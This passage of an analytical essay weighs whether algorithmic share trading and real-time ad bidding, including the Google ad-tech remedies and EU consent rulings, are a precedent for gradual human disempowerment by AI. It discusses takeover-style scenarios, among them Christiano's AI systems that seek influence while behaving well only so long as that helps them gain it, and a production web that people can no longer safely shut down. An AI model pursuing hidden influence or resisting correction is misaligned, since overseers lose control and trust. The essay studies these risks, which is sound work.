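| Publishers may use DFP without AdX, and AdX without DFP | Yes |
| AdX sends live bids to Prebid and to rival ad servers | Yes |
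| Google ends Last Look and Unified Pricing Rules | Yes |
| The order lasts 15 years | Six years |

A monitor will be able to examine Google's documents and source code, and the order will apply worldwide.

Brinkema wrote that a forced sale of AdX would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", a phrase she took from the evidence (National Law Review, *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*). Under an earlier ruling against Microsoft, the government also had to show a strong causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly, but the court found that lawful advantages had also helped Google. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, adds two less noticed reasons against a sale: no buyer had committed to purchasing AdX, and the judge thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway.

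Montoya, a critic of the decision, points to evidence that Google had repeatedly replaced one abandoned tactic with another, which a sale would have made harder. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) presents the outcome as a victory and notes that Google's executives kept offering new concessions while testifying. That is some evidence that Google could have changed the rules of these auctions all along, and became willing to once a court made refusing risky.

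The break-up failed partly because of complexity that Google's own business decisions had helped create. Google merged AdX with DFP into one product in 2018, which made AdX hard to sell. Connecting AdX to Prebid would be easier, and Prebid's president said in AdExchanger's *The Google Antitrust Remedies Are Too Little, Too Late* that it would be easy. The speed of the auctions had little to do with the failure, since engineers can change software that runs in milliseconds. Competition didn't prevent reform either, as the court had objected that there was too little of it.

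The order also doesn't cover a lot of advertising. It applies to display ads on the open web, and Google argues for a narrow reading that excludes many pre-arranged deals. The rules on fair bidding don't apply to DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers. By the rough estimate given earlier, real-time bidding on the wider web and in apps is less than a fifth of US digital advertising, and the order covers only part of that. Digiday's *Google’s ad tech remedies decoded* argues that Google's power rests mainly on its control of advertisers' demand and on data nobody else can see.

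The judgment wasn't final in mid-November 2026. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight* that the Justice Department and Google disagreed about deadlines and who would check compliance. Google intends to appeal the finding that it broke the law, according to Digiday's *Google’s antitrust troubles aren’t over*. It has also asked a New York court to delay a separate trial over its ad technology business, but the Daily Mail and other publishers oppose the delay.

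European officials have taken a harder line, at least in principle. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own ad services. Digiday's *The EC further pushes to rein-in Google’s ad tech monopoly* summarises the findings, including a claim that DV360 had cut its bids on rival exchanges. The Commission has said a sale may be necessary, but it let Google propose a remedy first, and Google offered mainly changes in conduct. Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement des activités* (2026) describes the US ruling as a new obstacle to a break-up in Europe.

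### The European rulings on consent

Many European websites ask visitors to accept tracking through a pop-up box that follows the Transparency and Consent Framework. The trade body IAB Europe wrote the framework's rules. The box turns the visitor's choices into a short code, which the site's software sends with the bid request so that each company receiving it can tell what the visitor agreed to.

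Belgium's data protection authority ruled in February 2022 that the system broke European privacy law. It said the information in the boxes was too vague for people to understand what would happen to their data, and that IAB Europe shared legal responsibility. It fined the organisation €250,000 and ordered it to produce a plan to fix the faults. IAB Europe replied that it only set a standard and didn't handle anybody's data.

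The Belgian appeal court referred the main legal questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In March 2024 that court held that the consent code is personal data when a company can link it to someone, for instance through an IP address. It also held that an organisation can be jointly responsible for data it never sees, if it influences why and how others process it. In May 2025 the Belgian court annulled the 2022 decision because of procedural errors, but agreed with the authority about the code, IAB Europe's responsibility for it and the fine. It did not hold IAB Europe responsible for everything companies later do with the data in the auctions.

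The rulings made it possible to hold an organization accountable for a technical standard it wrote, but they didn't stop the auctions. IAB Europe revised the framework while the case continued, and by 2025 the version the courts had ruled on was out of date.

Speed causes harm in real-time ad bidding because the software sends a visitor's data to many companies before the visitor can reconsider, and nobody can retrieve the data afterward. But people decide beforehand what a bid request will contain. The OpenRTB standard doesn't require a code that identifies the visitor, so a request without one is already valid.

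If Johnson and colleagues are right, a publisher that removed the code while its rivals kept it might lose half its income from those visitors. If Marotta and colleagues are right, it would lose very little, and publishers are giving up their readers' privacy for almost nothing. In both cases, the companies that collect and sell the data have a reason to keep the code.

An owner with enough control can change the system quickly, as Apple did in 2021 when it required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, and in February 2022 Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. Apple also sells advertising, and in 2025 France's competition authority fined it €150 million for how it had applied the rule, which the authority said was especially hard on smaller publishers.

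## Whether these markets are a precedent for gradual disempowerment

Apple, the SEC and several courts have changed how the two markets work, which suggests that people don't always lose control of what they automate. But this history is evidence about gradual disempowerment only if the markets went through the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### The same cause or only a resemblance

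A precedent here is an earlier case in which the same cause operated. Two cases can look alike but have different causes. Suppose two bookshops on a street close, one because its customers now buy online and the other because its owner has retired. Only the first closure would help the owner of the record shop next door judge that shop's prospects.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions stop serving people because they stop needing them. Software that trades without human approval seems to fit this account. If a market came to need people less, it supports the thesis if people then lost out and counts against it if they kept their influence. If the market still needs people as much as before, its record isn't evidence either way, however good it has been.

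The account has five parts, and they fit the two markets unequally.

| Part of the account | Share trading | Ad bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Competition pushes firms to delegate | Close match for execution decisions | Close match for execution, partial for strategy |
| The economy stops needing human labour | Only within the trade itself | Only within the trade itself |
| Human demand stops mattering | No match | No match, apart from fraud |
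| The effects spread to culture and the state | Weak match | Partial match, through the media that ads pay for |
| People can't reverse the change | No match so far | No match so far, except for data already sent |

### Pressure to delegate

Competition left market makers and ad bidders little choice but to automate, which is the kind of pressure Kulveit and colleagues predict. Nobody had to plan the change, as they also expect.

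But the pressure to automate depended on the rules, since batch auctions would reward speed much less. It also didn't reach everyone, because the pension fund could still approve each small sale by hand. And the race to trade on stale quotes gives a firm's owners no reason to let software decide how much of their capital to risk.

Kulveit and colleagues expect lighter regulation to add to the pressure to replace workers with AI, because employers must pay minimum wages and social security for workers but not for AI. Share trading is partly an exception, since European firms that trade by algorithm need a kill function and repeat limits, while a person trading by hand needs neither. Ad bidding fits the prediction better, because it had been sending out visitors' data for about a decade before the Belgian authority ruled against the consent boxes.

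### The need for human labour

Until the mid-1990s, nearly every US share trade needed a person. A walkout by the specialists on the NYSE floor could have stopped much of the market, but no group of traders can stop a matching engine by walking out. People therefore lost some of the leverage they had within the trade because they were needed.

But the thesis is about the whole economy, and labour's share of US GDP stayed near 60% while trading went electronic. People who lost jobs on the trading floor could look for others, and trading firms hired programmers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI, unlike earlier automation, will be able to do those other jobs too. Neither market has been a test of that. The pension fund's money still comes from its members' wages, and so does most of the money people spend on the cars they see advertised.

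Healthy wages so far offer little reassurance, though. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise while machines take over some of the work, then collapse before machines can do all of it. If that model is roughly right, we would expect a long period of stable wages early on whether or not the thesis is correct.

### Whose demand the markets serve

In a large part of share trading, both the buyer and the seller are programs. These programs rarely keep the shares they buy, which end the day with pension funds, private investors and other owners. Similarly, a car maker buys ads because it hopes people will buy its cars.

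Methbot came closest to a market without human demand, because its audience included no people. But all the money still came from companies hoping to reach people, and the scheme collapsed once those companies learned that no people were seeing their ads.

Owning assets does not guarantee influence, however. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A pension fund's members might likewise keep their shares in an economy that grew mainly by serving somebody or something else. This is a gap in the argument from ownership, but share trading is not an example of it, because the fund's members already had little say over the companies they owned before trading was automated.

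### Effects on the state

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that gain from automation to use their money to shape policy. There are traces of this in share trading. Established exchanges and Citadel Securities, for example, tried to block IEX's plans. People ran these campaigns, as they do in older industries, but the campaigns still fit the thesis, which requires only that institutions follow their incentives. However, the campaigns failed, and no government depends on share trading or ad auctions for most of its revenue in the way that a rentier state depends on oil.

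Kulveit and colleagues also describe a subtler danger, that a remedy in one place can create dependence somewhere else. They give the example of redistribution. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them, they depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Apple's tracking rule is a small case of the same problem. It gave iPhone owners a choice that years of legal complaints had not, but they have that choice because Apple allows it, and Apple also sells advertising.

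### Advertising and the media it pays for

Advertising pays for much of what people read and watch, so real-time bidding affects which sites earn enough to continue. This gives publishers a reason to write whatever attracts higher bids, even though the bidding programs don't choose the articles.

Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to drift towards whatever software favours, and compare this to creators who already cater to the quirks of recommendation systems. Made-for-advertising sites are a similar case. They grew because their pages suited the bidding programs, though hardly anyone had asked for those pages. Advertisers have since almost stopped buying from them, which is a much better recovery than the gradual disempowerment thesis would suggest. But advertisers stopped because they were wasting money. If the pages had sold cars while misleading readers, advertisers would not have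 had that reason to stop.

Social networks probably affect people's attention more than the open web does. They earn more from ads, and on most of them the owner's software selects both the posts and the ads. Kulveit and colleagues write that testing and recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, but they don't measure how much. Newspapers and television channels were also selling their audiences' attention long before ad sales were automated. Kulveit and colleagues fear a larger change, in which AI replaces people as the makers and audience of culture. Ad auctions do not cause that, although they can fund sites full of machine-written pages.

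### Whether people can go back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the permanent disempowerment of surviving people as losing influence and permanently lacking any realistic way to regain it. Losing influence temporarily, or over one market, does not meet this definition.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described on the podcast AXRP (2021) how a loss might become permanent. If people delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, he argued, this would be hard to reverse because nobody would have an alternative and the system would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried.

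The software in these markets can't stop people from pausing or changing them. CME paused its market for five seconds, a court ordered Google to change its auctions, and Taiwan's exchange replaced one matching rule with another. The software's owners have challenged some changes legally and have sometimes lost. A reader commenting on one of Christiano's essays argued that scenarios like his ultimately require AI systems to control military force that people can't overcome. Trading and bidding programs don't control any military force.

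Christiano's point about alternatives fits these markets better. When some firms went back to trading by hand during the Flash Crash, they couldn't keep up, and no one could run today's market from a trading floor. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that the loss becomes permanent because delegation weakens people's abilities until they can no longer challenge the system, and so nobody can undo the delegation.

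People could still change the rules of share trading after they lost the ability to do the work themselves. Senators who did not understand high-frequency trading helped to restrain it because they could rely on specialists, regulators and courts. This arrangement might still work if AI also took over the work of those specialists and regulators, but people would then have to contest one automated system with the help of another.

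Some harm in these markets is already irreversible. Once a bid request has sent out a visitor's data, the visitor can't get that privacy back, but people can still change future requests.

### What volume proves

Figures such as "half of all share trading" are a poor measure of how much people have handed over to algorithms, as a simple chain of trades shows. An investor sells 1,000 shares at $50. Four market makers buy and resell them in turn, and a second investor buys them from the last. Each market maker earns a tenth of a cent a share on average, or $1.

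| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trades that involve a market maker | 5 of 5 |
| Purchases and sales made by market makers | 8 of 10 |
| Turnover | $250,000 |
| Value that passed from one investor to another | $50,000 |
| Market makers' combined income | $4 |

Software takes part in every trade but receives 0.008% of the value of the shares as income. If eight market makers had handled the shares instead of four, there would have been nine trades and $450,000 of turnover, with the same change of ownership.

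Something similar happened during the Flash Crash. In 14 seconds, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 futures contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. These trades were almost half of the total at the time, according to Chesterman (2020), who describes the programs as passing the same positions back and forth like a hot potato. At roughly $55,000 a contract, the firms traded about $1.5 billion, with a net purchase of $11 million.

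The volume of automated trading shows that a market can run at great scale without anyone approving individual trades, but not who decides what the trading is for. A company's income from a system can understate its control, because the company may earn little and still decide who gets to use the system.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. Unsupervised spending seems the most useful here, but it needs a careful definition. The car maker's £2 million could count as entirely unsupervised, because no one approves the bids, or as entirely supervised, because a manager set the budget and can stop the campaign. A market maker with $10 billion of daily turnover would also add about $5 billion of purchases a day to the total while risking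 only a small part of that, so the measure would have the same flaw as turnover.

A better version would count spending after resales and sort it by the highest level at which a person decided anything. It would also record when someone last reviewed the purpose and the budget. The car maker's campaign would then count as automated execution and partly automated strategy, with an objective set by a person. An agent that put its profits into new lines of business that no one had chosen would belong to a different class. Growth in that class would be much stronger evidence for the thesis than growth in the number of bid requests.

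Researchers could also ask whether people get what they would have chosen themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people are disempowered when they use language models, describes a possible link to gradual disempowerment. Teams of people and AI might produce work that expresses different values from what people would produce alone, and still outcompete them by being more efficient. For trading agents, researchers could compare each purchase with the owner's stated wishes. The DX results suggest they would sometimes find purchases that didn't match those wishes, because the screen layout influenced agents there more than their owners' written strategies did.

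Any average measure of human influence can hide whose influence it counts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale of human agency from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that the scale doesn't specify how influence is divided among people. Share trading could score well on such a scale even if small investors gained protection at the expense of pension funds.

### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes an economy that has become closed off from people. The story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers find it can do most of their jobs, and related tools take over engineering and other work. For a while almost everyone benefits, as goods become cheaper and many workers who lose their jobs receive generous payments.

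Fully automated companies can negotiate faster, so they prefer to deal with one another, and companies that keep human staff fall behind. Eventually a group of companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing, called the production web, can supply everything its members need. They pursue a mixture of profit, size and status that their software learned by imitating human managers. Auditors find no records they can follow, and even the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people. By the time everyone agrees that they are not, people depend on them for basic needs and can't safely shut them down.

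Critch and Russell break the story into four steps: the technology spreads because it helps its users, competition moves control to software, people fail to agree on when to slow down, and the closed group then has no economic reason to protect anyone. Both markets have gone through the first two steps, at least for execution decisions. Their record on the third is mixed, since regulators agreed on circuit breakers but no major exchange has replaced its main market with batch auctions.

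Neither market has reached the fourth step, and share trading could not reach it alone. Suppose both investors leave and the four market makers go on trading the same 1,000 shares among themselves. Whatever one gains, another loses, so together they make nothing from trading but still have to pay for staff, fees and electricity. Their only other income would be the dividends on the supermarket's shares, which come from people buying groceries. A production web can keep going because its members make steel, power and machines for one another, whereas market makers produce nothing that could sustain a closed loop.

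Ad bidding also depends on customers outside the ad market. The market could lose its human audience before it lost its human customers, for instance if people sent agents to shop for them and advertisers tried to persuade the agents. Even then, the money would belong to a person who wanted, say, a car. The market would stop depending on human customers only if the buyers were something like automated haulage companies that worked for automated mines.

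The danger in this scenario comes from the companies that issue the shares and buy the ads. Exchanges would handle a production web's orders like any others, and their turnover might look normal. An economy could close itself off from people without any visible change in either market, so we can draw only limited reassurance from these markets.

### An economy with nobody at the end

The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a similar future in his Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Software replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and an algorithm replaces the chief executive. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. Each step is profitable, and the economy keeps growing even though no person consumes what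 it produces.

Alexander also gives the best argument against his own scenario. The earliest companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to companies that sold to people. Investment works the same way, so people should always be the final customers and owners. A closed loop of companies that trade only with each other would have to form by accident. His example is a company that makes mining robots and accepts steel as payment, and a steel company that accepts robots. He does not claim to know whether a real economy could produce such a loop.

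He also worries that each layer of companies serves the layer below it slightly badly. If every layer kept 99% of what the one below it wanted, only about 37% would be left after 100 layers. He gives the example of people in high-speed trading who were considering floating platforms between New York and London to exploit small delays in prices, an activity that already seems remote from anybody's needs.

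The race for speed fits that description, since investors pay for it without wanting it. But the cost the London study found is a tiny part of each trade, so the drift is small. Perhaps a handful of layers separate one investor from another, and competition among market makers has kept most of them cheap.

One reader replied to Alexander that software can't replace the consumer, because even if most people became economically irrelevant, a few million very rich owners would still want things. This offers little reassurance about human influence, since nearly everyone could lose theirs while the economy continued to serve human demand. Alexander did not expect his scenario to happen, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably arrive before anyone could build a whole economy around it.

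### The case for an early stage

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow drift followed by a sudden breakdown. The drift begins because machine learning is better at goals that are easy to measure. It can learn to persuade a voter more easily than it can learn to help the voter make a good decision. People set measurable targets that stand in for what they want, and over time meeting those targets does less to get them what they want. For example, investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers misled them into believing their money was affecting the world.

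Ad bidding has early examples of this in made-for-advertising sites and in campaigns that collect brochure downloads instead of buyers. Advertisers did notice the sites and turn away from them, but that is consistent with Christiano's view. He expects people to keep correcting bad targets for a while, until the whole system becomes too complex for them to correct.

The breakdown comes from AI systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes several automated systems to fail, their failures cause others, and people cannot recover because they depend on too many of these systems. The Flash Crash has some of these features, since it began in a nervous market and many firms' systems stopped trading at once. But none of the programs involved was seeking influence, and people were ready to buy.

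Critch and Russell cite the crash as a case of harm that no one in particular was responsible for, and write that people were able to intervene and reverse the damage. This overstates the effect of intervention. Most prices had recovered before anyone cancelled a trade, and the cancellations covered only 5.5 million shares, according to IT Brew (2025).

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, also draw lessons from high-frequency trading, though they note that trading programs are far simpler than the AI agents they have in mind. They expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants bargain constantly on people's behalf. Two travellers' assistants might compete for the same hotel room, with one giving way in return for a payment it can use in its next negotiation. People with weaker assistants would lose a little in each negotiation, and they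 would be negotiating far more often. The paper proposes limiting how easily a crisis among agents can spread to the rest of the economy, a property it calls permeability, and cites the Flash Crash as a warning. The crash did surprisingly little damage outside the markets, but a crisis among agents that also book hotels, buy supplies and pay bills could do more.

Both failures and successful repairs fit the view that these markets are an early stage of gradual disempowerment, because Christiano expects both. To be testable, the view needs a more specific prediction, such as each repair taking longer than the last or more repairs needing AI. The record here doesn't clearly show either trend. Researchers reconstructed the Flash Crash from trading records within months, and advertisers nearly eliminated one kind of waste in three years.

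### The case that delegation can stay within bounds

The opposite reading is that people can hand over millions of small decisions and keep the important ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* supports this view of AI in general, describing it as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and arguing that this doesn't require drastic policy changes. Share trading is a fairly good example. The rules that followed the Flash Crash limited what programs could do without anyone having to understand the code, and investors pay less to trade than they used to.

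Limits on each firm do not necessarily make the whole market safe, however. Min et al. found that the methods of organisations known for high reliability can reduce the danger of a technical failure within an algorithmic trading firm, but can also make the whole market less stable under some conditions. The market makers' automatic stops during the Flash Crash are an example. Somebody therefore has to oversee the market as a whole, and in both industries regulators and courts have done so, with much dispute.

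*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) says that gradual scenarios leave out this kind of argument. Jedlička finds that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it, so the society they describe moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects countries to diverge because their laws and institutions differ. His "social singularity" is a break in society caused by people expecting advanced AI. It could change or stop the development of that AI before it arrives.

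Evidence from both markets partly supports him. Public anger at high-frequency trading led to hearings and new rules, many iPhone owners refused tracking when given the choice, and Europe has treated ad auctions differently from the United States. Jedlička expects people whose income depends on AI to defend it as a bloc. But publishers who relied on Google's ad server testified against the company, so people don't always defend what they depend on economically.

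The timing supports the other side, because high-frequency trading already made up about half or more of US share trading when the public attacks on it began, and still made up about half nine years later. Opposition changed the conditions under which trading was automated but did little to reduce the amount of automation. The machine-breakers had less success, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived.

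Kulveit and colleagues can also reply that they did consider resistance. They argue that the process would weaken people's means of stopping it, including strikes and protests. The campaigners against high-frequency trading had votes, jobs and human officials to appeal to, so their success doesn't show how a society without that leverage would fare. Jedlička could answer that people would act while they still had that leverage. He doesn't claim that they are bound to win, and he warns against survivorship bias, the error of expecting things to go well because the past societies we know about are the ones that survived.

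### The case that both markets are too narrow

Perhaps neither side should rely much on these markets. Their programs choose prices and quantities, but people elsewhere still earn the money, own the companies and enforce the law. The most important part of the thesis is an economy that no longer needs human work, and we can learn little about that from two markets in an economy that still does.

This objection weakens the optimists' case as much as the pessimists'. If the markets stayed under control because they still depended on investors and customers, their good record doesn't show that an economy without that dependence would stay under control too. The markets are still useful evidence, though. They are consistent with the claim that competition makes firms delegate, and people kept their say over both markets even after trading and bidding became too fast for them to follow.

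These markets would be better evidence about gradual disempowerment if agents began to take over choosing methods and goals. Suppose a pension fund let an agent decide which companies to own, how to vote at their annual meetings and when to change its own instructions. The fund's members would still own the shares. Seeing whether they could find out what the agent was doing, disagree with it and get a different decision would test the thesis much more closely than anything in the history of algorithmic trading.
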